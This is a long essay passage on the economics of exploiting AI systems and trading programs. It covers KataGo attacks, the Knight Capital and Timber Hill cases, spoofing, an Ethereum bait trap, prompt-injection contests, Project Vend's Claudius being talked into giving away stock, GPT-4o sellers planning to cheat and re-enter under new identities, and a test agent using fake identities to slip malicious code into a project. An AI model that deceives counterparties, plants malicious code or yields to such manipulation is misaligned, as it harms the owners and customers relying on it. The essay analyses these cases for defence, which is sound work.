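If publicity cut the imaginary exploit's earnings by the full 58%, to \$4,200 a day, the attacker would need 71 days to break even instead of 30. A steady decline can be worse than a sudden drop. If the daily gain halves every 20 days, the total comes to slightly less than \$300,000 however long the exploit keeps working, so the attacker never recovers the cost.

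McLean and Pontiff's signals are patterns across the whole stock market, not flaws in one firm's program, so their percentages are only a rough guide to the profits from exploiting such a flaw. Someone who beats a particular program won't publish the method, but each trade leaves a record, and rivals who notice the same flaw will compete for the same money.

Organisations often leave software flaws open after a fix is published. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack. In May 2017, intruders entered the credit agency Equifax through a flaw for which a patch had been available since March, and the company didn't discover them until late July.

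A patch can lower the cost of an attack. By comparing the software before and after the patch, an attacker can find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. An attacker who finds the flaw this way for \$10,000 instead of \$300,000 breaks even in one day.

Similarly, in the Go arms race, each new adversary generally beat the earlier victims as well as the one it had trained against. An owner who falls behind on updates is therefore exposed to attacks developed for a better-defended version.

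Companies that build products on language models often keep the same model version for months, because a new version could break software they have already tested. During that time, the model is close to the fixed victim that Wang and colleagues assumed. If the exploit depends only on the model's weights, 90 days is a realistic lifetime, and the hypothetical attacker makes \$600,000. The company can still shorten the exploit's lifetime by changing the agent's instructions or adding a filter.

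An exploit may still work on a new version of a model. Many of the successful attacks from the Gray Swan contest also worked on models outside it. Newer models also aren't always more robust. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, resisted automated attacks less well than Fable 5.

### Agents that are slow to revise

An agent can be a nearly fixed target even when its owner expects it to adapt. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* with a simulated market called Bazaar. A language model acted as a merchant, competing with three simple programs to sell to 24 customers. In each round, every merchant offered each customer a product and a price without seeing the others' offers, and the customer chose the best deal.

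The products had three features, each with five levels, which gave 125 combinations. The model couldn't see what a customer valued and had to learn it from which offers won. It kept written notes on each customer and on its general strategy.

After 30 rounds, half the customers changed. Each of them swapped how much they valued two of the features, at some point between rounds 31 and 40, without any announcement. A customer who had mostly wanted feature A might now mostly want feature B. The merchant's costs stayed the same. Ahmed and colleagues then compared the model's share of wins with these customers just before the change and about 30 to 40 rounds after it:

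| Model | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −19.2 |

The best models recovered in 5 to 15 rounds, while Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm, took about 30. The two models that recovered worst, GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had learned fastest before the change, with win rates rising by 46 and 40 points over the first 30 rounds.

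The models seem to have noticed the problem, since their notes recorded the losses within a few rounds. But those that failed to recover then settled on one new theory about the customer and kept adjusting it, even when it was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 headed one of its lists of offers "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE." Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble revising their beliefs, not detecting the change. An owner who relies on an agent to notice problems may therefore get a correct warning but no useful response.

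Nobody in Bazaar was trying to exploit the models. The customers were artificial, the rivals followed simple rules, and each affected customer changed only once. Ahmed and colleagues advise against treating the exact figures as forecasts. Still, a merchant that keeps making the wrong offer for 30 rounds would give a rival plenty of time to profit, so slow revision affects the payoff condition in the same way as a slow software patch.

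Revising quickly also has risks when a rival can predict the changes. Bazaar's three simple programs adjusted their profit margin for each customer, raising it by about \$1 on average after a win and cutting it by about 50 cents after a loss, with a minimum of \$1. Ahmed and colleagues made the rises larger than the cuts so that a merchant couldn't easily exploit the programs by underbidding once.

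A merchant could profit from the same rule by letting one program win a customer ten times in a row. That program's margin would rise from \$1 to about \$11, and it would take about 20 losses to bring it back down. During those losses, the merchant could charge the customer far more than before and still win, unless one of the other two programs made a better offer.

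## Human supervision and legal penalties

In Go, nobody can stop a game to save a player from a trap, and exploiting an opponent's weakness is legal. In markets and computer networks, people monitor the programs, exchanges can halt trading, and courts can punish attackers. These measures don't remove a program's weaknesses, but they can interrupt an attacker who is still looking for one and take back some of what the attacker earns.

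### What a spectator could have done for KataGo

KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary are a good argument for human supervision. In the game that Wang's team annotated, the adversary began encircling KataGo's ring of stones about 115 moves before KataGo's last chance to save it. At ten seconds a move, that is about 19 minutes. An amateur might have found the saving moves, so a spectator with the power to overrule KataGo could have won the game for it.

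The spectator would have had to watch the board to notice the attack, because KataGo's confidence that it would win typically stayed above 99% until just before the capture. A company that calls in a person only when its agent is unsure would have no protection against a similar attack.

KataGo also plays far better than the spectator, so a move that looks wrong to an amateur is usually right. If large rings matter in 0.1% of natural games, the upper end of Wu's estimate, and the spectator wrongly saw danger in 2% of them, there would be about 20 false alarms for every real one. Each needless correction would probably make KataGo play worse. Against an opponent who builds a ring in every game, nearly all the alarms would be real. A weaker player's supervision is therefore most useful during an attack, but the supervisor may not know that one is happening. Telling the spectator to look only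 for rings would avoid most of the false alarms, but this is possible only after someone has discovered the attack.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

People can also fail to stop a program that is obviously misbehaving. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million in about 45 minutes. Nobody had attacked it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update that a technician had copied to only seven of eight servers.

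The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code filled a large order by sending many small ones, but a change in 2005 had disabled the part that made it stop. On the morning of the failure, it received 212 customer orders and kept sending small orders for each, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails naming the faulty code, but the emails weren't meant as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed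 the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old code on those servers too.

Forty-five minutes was too little for Knight's staff because they could see that something was wrong but not what was causing it, and their guess at the cause made it worse. Nineteen minutes would probably have been enough for a Go spectator, who can see the whole problem on the board.

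An automatic limit can stop faulty orders before anyone has found the fault. Knight had set a \$2 million limit on the account where the shares were piling up, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about \$6.65 billion in unwanted positions, built up at an average of nearly \$2.5 million a second. At that pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the orders within about a second.

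Even someone who knew about the fault in advance could have collected only part of the \$460 million, because other traders also took the other side of Knight's orders. The SEC found that some of them got better prices, and others worse prices, than they otherwise would have.

### Halts and cancelled trades

Exchanges have their own automatic limits, called circuit breakers. In the US, trading in a large company's shares normally pauses for five minutes if the price reaches a limit, usually 5% above or below its recent average, and stays there for 15 seconds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops all US share trading for 15 minutes.

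Circuit breakers give people time to work out what is happening, which Knight's staff needed. They help much less against an attacker who takes a little at a time. A trick that gains 0.01% per trade could run for years without pushing any price near the edge of its price band. Circuit breakers mostly interrupt attacks that people would have noticed anyway.

Automatic limits can also give an attacker a new target. Suppose a market maker's program switches itself off after losing \$1 million in a day. A rival who can cause that loss, even at some expense, could then trade without that competitor until the program restarts. The limit still protects the owner from a much larger loss, but its threshold should be hard for outsiders to guess.

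Exchanges can also cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices. When their rules don't allow this, the loser can only ask the other trader to reverse the trade. Svend Egil Larsen, one of the two Norwegian traders who beat Timber Hill's program, told the Financial Times that UBS had forgotten to set a minimum price on one of its trading programs and had sold him shares cheaply. UBS phoned to ask him to reverse the trade, and he declined, according to *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, AmCham Norway's reprint of the newspaper's report. Public blockchains have no exchange official to appeal to.

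Trade cancellations and trading halts mostly affect attacks that move prices a long way. They push a sensible attacker towards small, frequent gains, which are also the hardest for the victim to notice in its own results.

### Checking what agents do

Language-model agents often work slowly enough for a person to check each action before it takes effect. Such a check stopped an AI agent in July 2026 during hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online identities to seek approval. The attempts failed, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

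Open-source maintainers expect strangers to send them bad code, and rejecting it is part of their job. Someone who has delegated shopping or email to an agent is more likely to read only its summary. In the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack normally counted as a success only if the agent's final reply showed the user no sign of trouble. To notice a successful attack, a user would usually have had to read the record of what the agent did.

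Even an imperfect reviewer can greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. At the success rate in that contest, an attacker would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5. If a reviewer catches a fraction $r$ of the harmful actions, the success rate falls from $p$ to $p(1-r)$. With $r = 0.8$, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts.

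The reviewer would also catch an average of $r/(1-r)$ harmful actions before the first one got through, which is four when $r = 0.8$. The owner would therefore usually have some warning of an attack. With a careless reviewer who catches 20%, the attacker would need only about 750 attempts, and the average number of warnings would fall to 0.25. Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them, and nobody acted on the 97 that Knight had.

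Checking 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, and the owner might as well do the work without the agent. Checking a random 5% would take about 25 minutes. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful actions in that sample, the chance of catching any particular one is 4%. That is poor protection against a backdoor that an attacker has to plant only once, but an attacker who needed to repeat a harmful action 100 times would have less than a 2% chance of escaping notice.

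Seeing an exploit repeatedly does not help a reviewer who can't recognise a single instance of it. Each trade in a market exploit may look reasonable, so that only the pattern reveals the exploit, and a person who approves trades one at a time would never see the pattern.

The other limit on human supervision is speed. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, which is quick for an organisation investigating unfamiliar behaviour, but Knight lost \$460 million in less than an hour.

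### How two traders beat Timber Hill

Timber Hill, owned by the US firm Interactive Brokers, ran a program that acted as a market maker in little-traded shares on the Oslo Stock Exchange. Larsen and another day trader, Peder Veiby, who didn't know each other, independently noticed that the program moved its buying and selling prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, as Information Age reported.

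Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) later described the method in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). The trader first bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's selling price, and the program raised its buying and selling prices. The trader then bought a few more at the new selling price, but not all that were on offer. The program withdrew the rest and raised its prices again. After several rounds, the program's buying price was higher than the trader had paid for the first block, and the trader sold everything back to it.

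An invented example shows why this was profitable. Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner, sells at 100, and moves both prices by half a krone after each trade. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, then buys 10 shares six more times at prices rising from 100.50 to 103. This raises the program's buying price to 102.50, and the trader sells the 1,000 shares at that price for a profit of 2,500 kroner. The buying price then drops to 102, and the trader sells the other 60 shares for about what they cost.

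If the program had instead moved its prices in proportion to the size of each trade, the six small purchases would have raised them by only 0.03 kroner in total. The trader would have had to sell at 99.53 and lost money.

The method also worked in reverse, starting with a large sale. It worked only with shares that few other people were trading, and the traders had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else's order could interfere. The program lowered its prices as the traders sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first. The traders sometimes lost money.

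The indictment covered 42 occasions for one trader, between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, and 30 for the other, between 9 January and 14 March 2008. Their gains before brokerage fees were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner. The published ruling replaces their names with letters, but AmCham Norway's reprint identifies the lawyer listed for the trader with the smaller gain as Larsen's, so the larger gain was presumably Veiby's. Together they made just under 400,000 kroner (roughly \$75,000 at the time), or about 5,500 kroner per occasion.

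The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times between December 2007 and March 2008, while the trading was still going on, and in February the exchange assigned someone to the case. On 14 March it halted trading in one of the shares, the shipping company Odfjell, because the price was swinging so much. One trader continued, either in other shares or after the halt, since the charges against him run to the end of the month. The exchange examined well over 100 cases before it sent in its report, according to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation from Norway's financial regulator.

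In October 2010, the Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a 120-day suspended sentence and ordered him to hand over 165,000 kroner. It gave Larsen a 90-day suspended sentence and ordered him to hand over 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in October 2011. The prosecution appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two. AmCham Norway's reprint dates the ruling 5 February 2012, apparently with the day and month swapped, and wrongly attributes the appeal to the traders.

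All five judges agreed that the traders had manipulated the market, as the law defined it, by sending misleading signals about demand and creating artificial prices. But the majority acquitted them under an unwritten exception in Norwegian law for conduct that fits the words of a criminal statute but that lawmakers did not mean to punish.

Judge Webster, who wrote the main opinion, reached this result with doubt. She gave weight to expert testimony that the market generally accepted such trading. The two men had traded openly on a small scale, with little risk of harm to anyone else, and had prompted Timber Hill to correct its program. She added that if a better program would cost more, a firm might reasonably choose a simple one and accept some losses to people who worked it out. She was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to a fixed pattern.

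Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, thought the traders should have reported the flaw to the regulator instead of using it for months. He also rejected the idea that they had merely beaten a bad trader. He argued that a person who traded like Timber Hill's program would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas a program repeats its mistake until the people responsible for it find out. KataGo was easy to attack for the same reason, since the version under attack was frozen and could not learn from its losses. Tønder seems right about this difference between people and programs, but it can equally be an argument for holding the program's owner responsible.

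The ruling left other traders unsure what was legal. A month later, in the talk *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), the prosecutor in the case asked whether anyone was now free to manipulate a market when the other party was a robot. He pointed to the majority's doubt, to new EU rules on market abuse, and to the possibility of confiscating gains without a criminal case.

### Spoofing in US futures markets

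US law is stricter about one way of misleading other traders' programs. The Commodity Exchange Act forbids spoofing, defined as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (quoted in Justia's *United States v. Coscia*, 2017). Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used two programs to spoof for about ten weeks in 2011. They placed a small order that he wanted to fill and much larger orders in the opposite direction, which made supply or demand appear to have changed. When prices moved in favour of the small order, the programs cancelled the large ones, often within milliseconds.

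Michael Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders in total and made about \$1.4 million in profit, or around \$3 per large order, according to Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017). A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

The Norwegians' trades would not fit this definition, because the traders really bought the shares and risked being stuck with them. Other US laws on market manipulation might still have applied. Coscia placed his large orders only to provoke a reaction and had arranged for them not to be filled.

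Prosecutors also have to prove intent. According to Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017), the judges relied heavily on testimony from the designer of Coscia's program, who said Coscia wanted it to act "[l]ike a decoy." A program trained only to make money, as the Go adversary was trained only to win, might learn to place decoy orders without anyone asking for them. Its owner could still be guilty if they noticed this and let it continue, but evidence of intent would be harder to find.

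### A trap for trading bots

The third case involved programs that themselves exploited other traders. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, people called validators take turns adding batches of transactions called blocks. Some trading bots look for large buy orders waiting to go into a block, then buy just before an order raises the price and sell just after. This is called a sandwich trade.

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who ran validators, placed eight orders as bait. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* describes what followed. Bots prepared sandwich trades around the bait and submitted them privately. An intermediary program normally kept a block's contents hidden until the validator signed for it. The brothers' validator signed with two important fields set to zero, and the intermediary, which did not check those fields,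 revealed the contents. The brothers then built their own block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. The bots therefore paid high prices for tokens they could no longer sell at a profit. The brothers made about \$25 million in 12 seconds.

US prosecutors charged the two men in May 2024 with wire fraud and related crimes. A jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim, and she found none. According to *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, she reasoned that the bait orders hadn't promised anyone a place in a particular block. The validator's signature committed the validator to propose the block or pay a penalty, but did not promise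 that the block would be valid.

Clarke distinguished the case from spoofing, which takes place on regulated markets whose rules forbid it. She called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use," according to Protos' *Code is Law*. She followed another New York judge, who in 2025 set aside a wire-fraud conviction over more than \$100 million taken from the trading platform Mango Markets.

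The ruling does not make such schemes legal. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report, quotes the judge as saying that the question was not whether the conduct was moral "or even whether it violated uncharged crimes." Steptoe suggests that binding terms of use might have brought the case closer to spoofing. A platform that wants the protection of fraud law may therefore need to put its users' promises in writing, much as the Go researchers had to choose a scoring rule before anyone could say who had won.

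### Adding the penalty to the calculation

An attacker who might be punished has to subtract the expected penalty from the payoff. If $q$ is the chance of punishment and $F$ is its cost to the attacker, then

$$\text{expected profit} = (\text{daily gain} \times \text{days the exploit survives}) - \text{cost of finding it} - qF$$

The hypothetical exploit from the discussion of changing opponents earns a profit of \$600,000 if it lasts 90 days. A 20% chance of a \$5 million penalty would cost the attacker \$1 million on average, leaving an expected loss of \$400,000. The attacker would break even if the chance of a penalty were 12%.

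The result depends heavily on who the attacker is:

| Attacker | Chance of punishment | Cost if punished | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known trader with a firm to lose | 20% | \$5 million | −\$400,000 |
| The same trader, better hidden | 5% | \$5 million | \$350,000 |
| Trader who only has to repay the profit | 20% | \$600,000 | \$480,000 |
| Person with only \$100,000 to take | 20% | \$100,000 | \$580,000 |
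| Thief in a country that won't cooperate | 1% | \$5 million | \$550,000 |

A penalty that only takes back the profit can't deter anyone who cares solely about money, because the attacker keeps the profit whenever nobody notices. The Norwegian court's confiscations were of this kind. Finextra reported that they roughly equalled what the two men had made, presumably after fees. The real punishment was the suspended sentences, the publicity, and the nearly two years between the charges and the final acquittal.

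Prison can deter people who have little money to lose. Someone who would pay \$1 million to avoid each year in prison would pay \$3 million to avoid Coscia's three-year sentence. For that person, \$1.4 million in profit would be worth the risk unless the chance of conviction was above about 47%, or 32% if conviction also meant repaying the money. Many people would pay more than that to stay out of prison, and many spoofers probably don't expect to be caught.

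Ethereum can penalize validators without a court. The network fined the brothers' validator for its invalid signature, so $q$ was close to 1. But the fine was only 1 ether, then worth about \$1,800, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*. The brothers made nearly 14,000 times as much. Even a penalty that is certain deters only if it is about as large as the gain, and a fixed fine can't match the gain from every possible exploit.

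Searching for an exploit can also lead to punishment. Confirming the trading trick with an edge of 0.01% took about 15,500 trades. If each trade had a one in 100,000 chance of starting an investigation, the attacker would have about a 14% chance of being investigated before knowing whether the trick worked. An attacker who can test on a private copy of the victim risks legal penalties only when using the exploit.

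These calculations assume that the attacker knows $q$, which the court cases make doubtful. In Norway, a trial court convicted the two traders, an appeal court acquitted them and the Supreme Court split three to two, so they could hardly have predicted the result from the statute. This uncertainty may deter a cautious firm, but a gambler may see a good chance of acquittal.

### Attackers the law does not reach

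Legal deterrence works best on attackers whom the authorities can identify and who have something to lose, and many potential attackers on stock exchanges fit that description. Orders reach an exchange through member firms, which know who their customers are, so investigators can trace a strange price movement to whoever placed the orders. A licensed trading firm that used an adversarial policy against a rival would risk its licence and its staff's careers as well as a fine.

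A network intruder needs no account in their own name. If the intruder works from a country that won't hand over suspects, $q$ may be close to zero. In 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of China's military over the Equifax break-in, with little prospect of arresting them. Another break-in adds little legal risk for someone who makes a living from stolen passwords and already faces years in prison.

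So the law makes exploitation much less attractive in regulated markets than in cybersecurity. For pseudonymous blockchain traders, the deterrent is somewhere in between. US authorities did identify the Peraire-Bueno brothers about a year after their trades, and foreign authorities froze \$3 million of the money.

Deterrence may also make an illegal exploit last longer for a criminal, because law-abiding traders leave it alone and don't compete to use it. If Norway's courts had made it clear in 2007 that the Timber Hill trick was a crime, fewer people would have tried it. But with fewer losses, Timber Hill might have taken longer to repair its program.

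### Rules for testers and defenders

In cybersecurity, the law restricts even people who look for weaknesses in order to fix them. The Go researchers did not need permission to attack their own copy of KataGo, but a security tester who breaks into a company's network without its consent commits a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. Testers therefore normally get written permission first.

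In a market, the owner's permission to test a trading program may not be enough. Timber Hill could have invited the two traders to test its program, but their trades would still have distorted a public price that other people relied on. Judge Tønder noted that the head of derivatives at the Norwegian bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because the swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's products. A firm that wants to find its program's weaknesses before a criminal does will usually have to test it in a simulation, which will contain errors.

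Unlike penalties for attackers, rules for defenders work even if nobody catches the attacker. Since 2011, the SEC has required brokers with direct access to US exchanges to have automatic controls that block mistaken orders and orders above a preset limit. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight, the first firm punished under this rule, had agreed to pay \$12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to the firm's reasons for being careful. The rule matters more before a disaster, when controls cost money and seem to do nothing.

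A rule can make a firm install controls, but it is harder to make the firm look for faults it hasn't yet encountered. In its own review, Knight concluded that it complied with the rule, but it didn't consider whether its order router could malfunction. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly \$7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data to set real prices. It fixed only that system, and its order router failed ten months later. The first patch to KataGo was similarly narrow and stopped only the pass attack.

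## Features of real deployments that make exploitation easier

Someone who attacks a shop's agent or a trading program often works under easier conditions than the adversary did against KataGo.

### Choosing when to engage

A Go player who starts a game has to play all of it, but a trader can wait for a good moment. Suppose a trick against a trading program gains 0.03% per trade in quiet markets, which make up 40% of trading time, and loses 0.02% in busy ones. An attacker who used it all the time would make nothing, because $0.4 \times 0.03 - 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0$. One who used it only in quiet markets would make 0.03% per trade. More generally, if $X$ is what an attack would earn under the conditions of the moment, and the attacker can recognise those conditions in advance, then

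$$E[\max(X, 0)] \ge \max(E[X],\, 0)$$

The left side is the average result of attacking only when it is profitable. The right side is the better of always attacking and never attacking. An owner who checked only the trick's average result would conclude that the program breaks even against it. Larsen and Veiby were selective in this way because their method worked only in shares that few other people were trading.

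An attacker can also choose the stakes. Someone who suspects a flaw in a shop's pricing agent can test it on fifty \$5 purchases and, if it works, use it on one \$5,000 order. The tests cost at most \$250, and the attacker can leave after a single success on the large order.

Selective engagement makes existing weaknesses more profitable but doesn't create new ones. Testing at small stakes makes weaknesses cheaper to find. A deployer can limit a new customer to small orders and raise the limit as the customer builds a record of honest dealing. But a patient attacker can behave well on small orders and then cheat on a big one, so the limit should stay below what the business can afford to lose to any one customer.

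### Partial gains and the need to respond

KataGo can blunder away a dozen stones and still win, leaving its record unaffected, but a business loses money on each mistake. A purchasing agent that buys 1,000 items a day at about \$50 each and pays 2% too much loses \$1,000 a day, however well it does everything else. An attacker can therefore profit from errors too small to decide a game of Go, so a business's system is more likely to have a weakness worth exploiting. The owner's main protection is a price limit enforced by software, such as a minimum margin on every sale. An attacker can still take the difference between the normal price and the limit, so a loose limit protects little.

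A business also has to deal with strangers. KataGo's owner can refuse a game, but a shop that ignores unfamiliar customers won't sell much, and a market maker earns money by quoting prices to anyone who wants to trade. An attacker can therefore query the business's program repeatedly, often for free, and learn how it makes decisions, which makes its weaknesses easier to find.

Suppose each message to a shop agent has an independent 1% chance of winning an unjustified discount. A customer who sends 140 messages has a 76% chance of getting at least one. If the shop ends conversations after 20 messages, the chance falls to 18%, and few honest customers need more than 20 messages to buy a snack.

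Agents sometimes keep responding when they could stop. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and property. Some buyer agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit. This happened most with weaker models on low budgets. Those buyers only wasted computing time, but an agent that can't end an exchange gives an attacker more chances to exploit it. Deployers can set a point at which the agent must stop.

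### New identities and staked guarantees

A shop can ban a customer who cheats, but the customer can come back under another name. A cheat who loses a good reputation therefore loses at most the time and money it takes to open a new account and build it up again. New accounts also reset limits on messages and order sizes, so when they are easy to open, it is easier to search for exploits and more profitable to cheat. New accounts are much harder to get on a regulated stock exchange.

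*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which reputation was at first the only restraint on sellers. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers could make high-quality goods for \$4 or low-quality goods for \$2, and could advertise either kind as high quality. The platform fixed prices at \$8 for goods advertised as high quality and \$3 for the rest. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

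In a second version of the market, sellers could also put down an \$8 deposit as a guarantee on each item they advertised as high quality. If the item was a fake, the buyer could pay \$1 to challenge it and receive the deposit.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, high quality | \$4 | \$4 |
| Honest, low quality | \$1 | \$1 |
| Low quality sold as high | \$6 | −\$4 |
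| The same, with a guarantee and a successful challenge | −\$2 | \$3 |

With reputation alone, about 13% of sales were fakes, an average of 45.8 out of 357 per run. Asked about their plans before they acted, all the sellers said they would take advantage of the final rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter. In 63.4% of answers, sellers showed an intention to shed a bad record by re-entering under a new identity. Lei and colleagues cite earlier research showing similar behavior among human sellers on eBay, where negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

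A stated plan is weaker evidence than a sale, and this market gave sellers little reason to change identity. The buyers had more money than they could spend and bought everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. The GPT-4o sellers were more honest than a seller that cared only about profit, which would have cheated every time. The buyers were too trusting. If they had expected sellers to maximise profit, they would have refused any product that was advertised as high quality but had no guarantee.

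With a guarantee, a seller's average profit on a fake is $6 - 8p$ dollars, where $p$ is the probability that the buyer challenges it. That is less than the \$4 from an honest sale when $p$ is above one quarter. When Lei and colleagues allowed guarantees, fakes fell to 14.0 of 461.6 sales, or about 3%. Sellers' total profit rose from \$1,234 to \$1,625, and buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from \$776 to \$1,485.

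The averages suggest that hardly any seller lost a deposit. An honest sale benefits both sides equally, while an unpunished fake leaves the seller \$10 ahead of the buyer. With guarantees available, the sellers' total was \$140 higher than the buyers', which is exactly \$10 for each of the 14 fakes. Any forfeited deposit would have narrowed that gap. Apparently these fakes either carried no guarantee or went unchallenged. A shopping agent's owner could avoid unguaranteed fakes by having the agent buy only guaranteed goods.

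A deposit protects against new identities because a cheat who changes names doesn't get it back. But how well guarantees worked depended on the financial pressure sellers faced. When sellers received messages about a price war, there were 8.0 fakes per run with guarantees and 9.8 without, a difference too small to be conclusive over five runs. Under two other kinds of financial pressure, guarantees almost eliminated fakes. Since buyers and sellers both ran GPT-4o, the experiment shows how rules change the behaviour of one fairly old model. It is much weaker evidence of how a newer model would fare as a buyer against a determined cheat.

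### Agents trained to please

Training rewarded KataGo for winning, but developers train language models to help whoever they are talking to. When a language model runs a shop, it talks to customers, who are often better off when the owner loses money.

In June 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which it and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

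The employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but they talked it into handing out numerous discount codes. It then let other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius offered prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

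An employee asked Claudius why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius said this was an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again, so an attacker could have reused an old trick.

Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. This explanation fits the discounts, though Anthropic did not test it by comparing Claude with a model trained differently. It doesn't fit all of the losses, some of which came from incompetence. When a customer offered \$100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for \$15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, which neither pleased the customer nor made money.

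Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a later phase in which the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, showed it what it had paid for each item, and let it collect payment before ordering. Money-losing weeks became rare. Anthropic counts the required cost and delivery checks among the changes that helped most.

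Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent that set targets and ruled on financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up an item's full price, while a discount gives up only part of it. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A deployer who wants a check on an agent's decisions should probably use a different model or a fixed rule that customers can't negotiate.

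The improvement may also be partly due to weaker attacks, since employees had grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. One employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed it and later announced that the colleague, Mihir, was now the actual chief executive.

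Anthropic then handed Claudius to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. It started with \$1,000 and could spend up to \$80 on a purchase without approval, and over three weeks the reporters got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Futurism's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* reported that Claudius refused improper requests until about 70 journalists joined the conversation. One of them sent it about 140 messages before it agreed to a free-for-all. Another told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had obviously made up, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius then cut every price to zero, according to the Journal's account, quoted by FlowingData.

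The \$80 limit applied to what Claudius bought, but not to what it gave away. The Journal's headline, preserved in AI Incident Database's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), put the total loss at hundreds of dollars, while Toohey's *AI vending machine lost \$1,000 to social engineering* (2025) put it at more than \$1,000.

Project Vend is good evidence that ordinary people can find weaknesses in helpful agents without any computing power. It provides little evidence about profit, because the reporters were invited to break the shop, and when the prices fell to zero the snacks went to anyone in the office. An agent that sold gift cards would have been a more profitable target.

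### Blind spots and ordinary outbargaining

An agent can also lose money because the other side negotiates better. That is a lack of skill, which a stronger model may fix. KataGo's loss was different, because novices could beat the program that defeated it.

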